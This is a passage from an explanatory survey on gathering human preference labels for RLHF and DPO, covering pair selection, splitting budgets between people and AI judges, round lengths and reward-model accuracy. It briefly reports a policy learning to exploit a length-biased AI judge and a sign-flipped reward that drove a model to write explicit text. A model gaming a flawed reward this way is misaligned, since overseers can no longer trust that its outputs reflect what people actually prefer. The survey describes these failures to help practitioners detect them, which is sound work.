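The benefit of large gaps is surprising, because the labels for such pairs are easy to predict and so add little to a reward model. The reason may be that, in DPO, a labelled pair also trains the policy towards one response and away from the other, and a clear contrast does this better than two similar responses. A robot method that learns only a reward from its labels does not get this benefit from an obvious pair.

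Better pairing may still help when very few labels are available. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, combined the Swiss system from chess tournaments, which matches players with similar records in each round, with an estimate of how informative each pairing would be. The combined method learned preferences significantly better than the other methods they tried, including random pairing. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proves a bound on the number of labels based on the difficulty of the particular problem rather than the worst case, and tests its method on existing preference datasets.

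When several annotators are available, the engineer can also choose who answers each query. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a method that selects the conversation and the annotator together, using the same determinant as D-optimal design, so a question about medicine might go to a nurse. According to the survey, nobody has fully studied how well the approximations behind such methods hold for large neural networks.

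### Dividing the budget between people and AI judges

A person may not need to answer a query if a program can predict the answer. One of the fixed rules that Melikidze and colleagues tested pairs a response from a large model with one from a small model of the same family and assumes, without using a judge, that the large model's response is better. The rule worked for DPO but not for training reward models.

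*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports the largest division of labour between people and programs. Fewer than 20 trained annotators worked on its data for about nine months. Each pair took 10 seconds to 5 minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. People verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, which would cost at most $350,000 at those prices. An automatic stage then sorted through tens of millions more. In a test on an earlier version of the data, adding 12 million unsorted pairs to the initial set barely improved the reward model, while adding sorted pairs improved it steadily.

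The paper credits the human work with most of the improvement, although the largest gains came in the automatic stage. Both can be true if the automatic stage depended on what the model had learned from the human labels. But the two contributions are then hard to separate, so another team can't use the result to decide what share of its budget to spend on people.

A hypothetical budget of $240 buys 600 human labels at $0.40 each, or 24,000 labels from an AI judge at $0.01 each. If people give the wrong answer to 10% of evenly matched pairs and the judge to 20%, and all these errors are random, each AI label carries a little over half as much information as a human one. The 24,000 AI labels then carry about as much information as 13,500 human labels. But a judge that always favours longer responses makes the same error every time, and more of its labels only train the policy to write needlessly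 long responses.

The engineer could spend $40 of the budget on 100 human labels for randomly chosen pairs that the judge has also labelled. With the error rates above, people and the judge would disagree on about 26 of them through random errors alone. If the judge chose the longer response in 20 of those 26 cases, chance would produce a split at least that uneven less than 1% of the time. The engineer could then change the judge's instructions or leave out pairs with very different lengths. Nie and colleagues filter their pairs by length and number of emoji so that the reward model doesn't learn to reward these surface features.

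*Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical method for dividing a fixed budget between correct answers, which are expensive, and people's preferences between AI-generated answers. The goal is to make the final estimate as precise as possible. The method is designed for estimating statistical quantities, such as an average, so it would need adapting before it could guide policy training.

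### What carries over from robots

The best-supported finding for robots, that labels should be collected on the current policy's outputs as it improves, also holds for text. This matters less when training changes the policy only slightly, as in the style tasks. Results on active selection are as mixed for text as for robots, and random selection remains competitive.

The language-model experiments above leave several other findings untested. Ziegler and colleagues used a falling schedule but didn't compare it with a constant one. Anthropic and Meta didn't vary the length of a round while keeping the number of labels fixed. None of the experiments tested a rule for stopping early that weighs the value of the next answer against its cost. The bounds for batches assume that the reward depends on a few known features, and nobody has identified such features for good writing.

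Without such tests, the length of a round depends mostly on logistics. Suppose ten annotators share 600 comparisons at four minutes each. With 20 rounds, each person works for 12 minutes per round. If checking the labels and retraining take two working days per round, the annotators wait a total of 40 days. Four rounds of 150 comparisons give each person an hour of work per round and cut the waiting to eight days. The team still judges three improved policies and can check the annotators' work before training each one.

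To measure how often annotators agreed, Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their queries to five people each. They also learned that annotators need a way to stop a run. One night, while the researchers were asleep and nobody else could intervene, a bug reversed the sign of the reward, and the model learned to write the sexually explicit text that annotators had rated lowest.

As with the car, falling accuracy on new labels may only mean that the policy has improved. Anthropic's final reward model predicted 74% of first-stage labels correctly but 67% of last-stage labels. Meta's strength ratings can help check for this. On helpfulness, its reward model was right about 81% of the pairs that people rated "significantly better", 68% of "better", 61% of "slightly better" and 55% of the closest pairs. If those groups made up 30%, 30%, 25% and 15% of one batch, and 10%, 20%, 35% and 35% of a later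 one, overall accuracy would fall from 68% to 62% even though the reward model was equally accurate within each group. If accuracy drops among the "significantly better" pairs, the reward model has probably fallen behind the policy, and the next round should start sooner.
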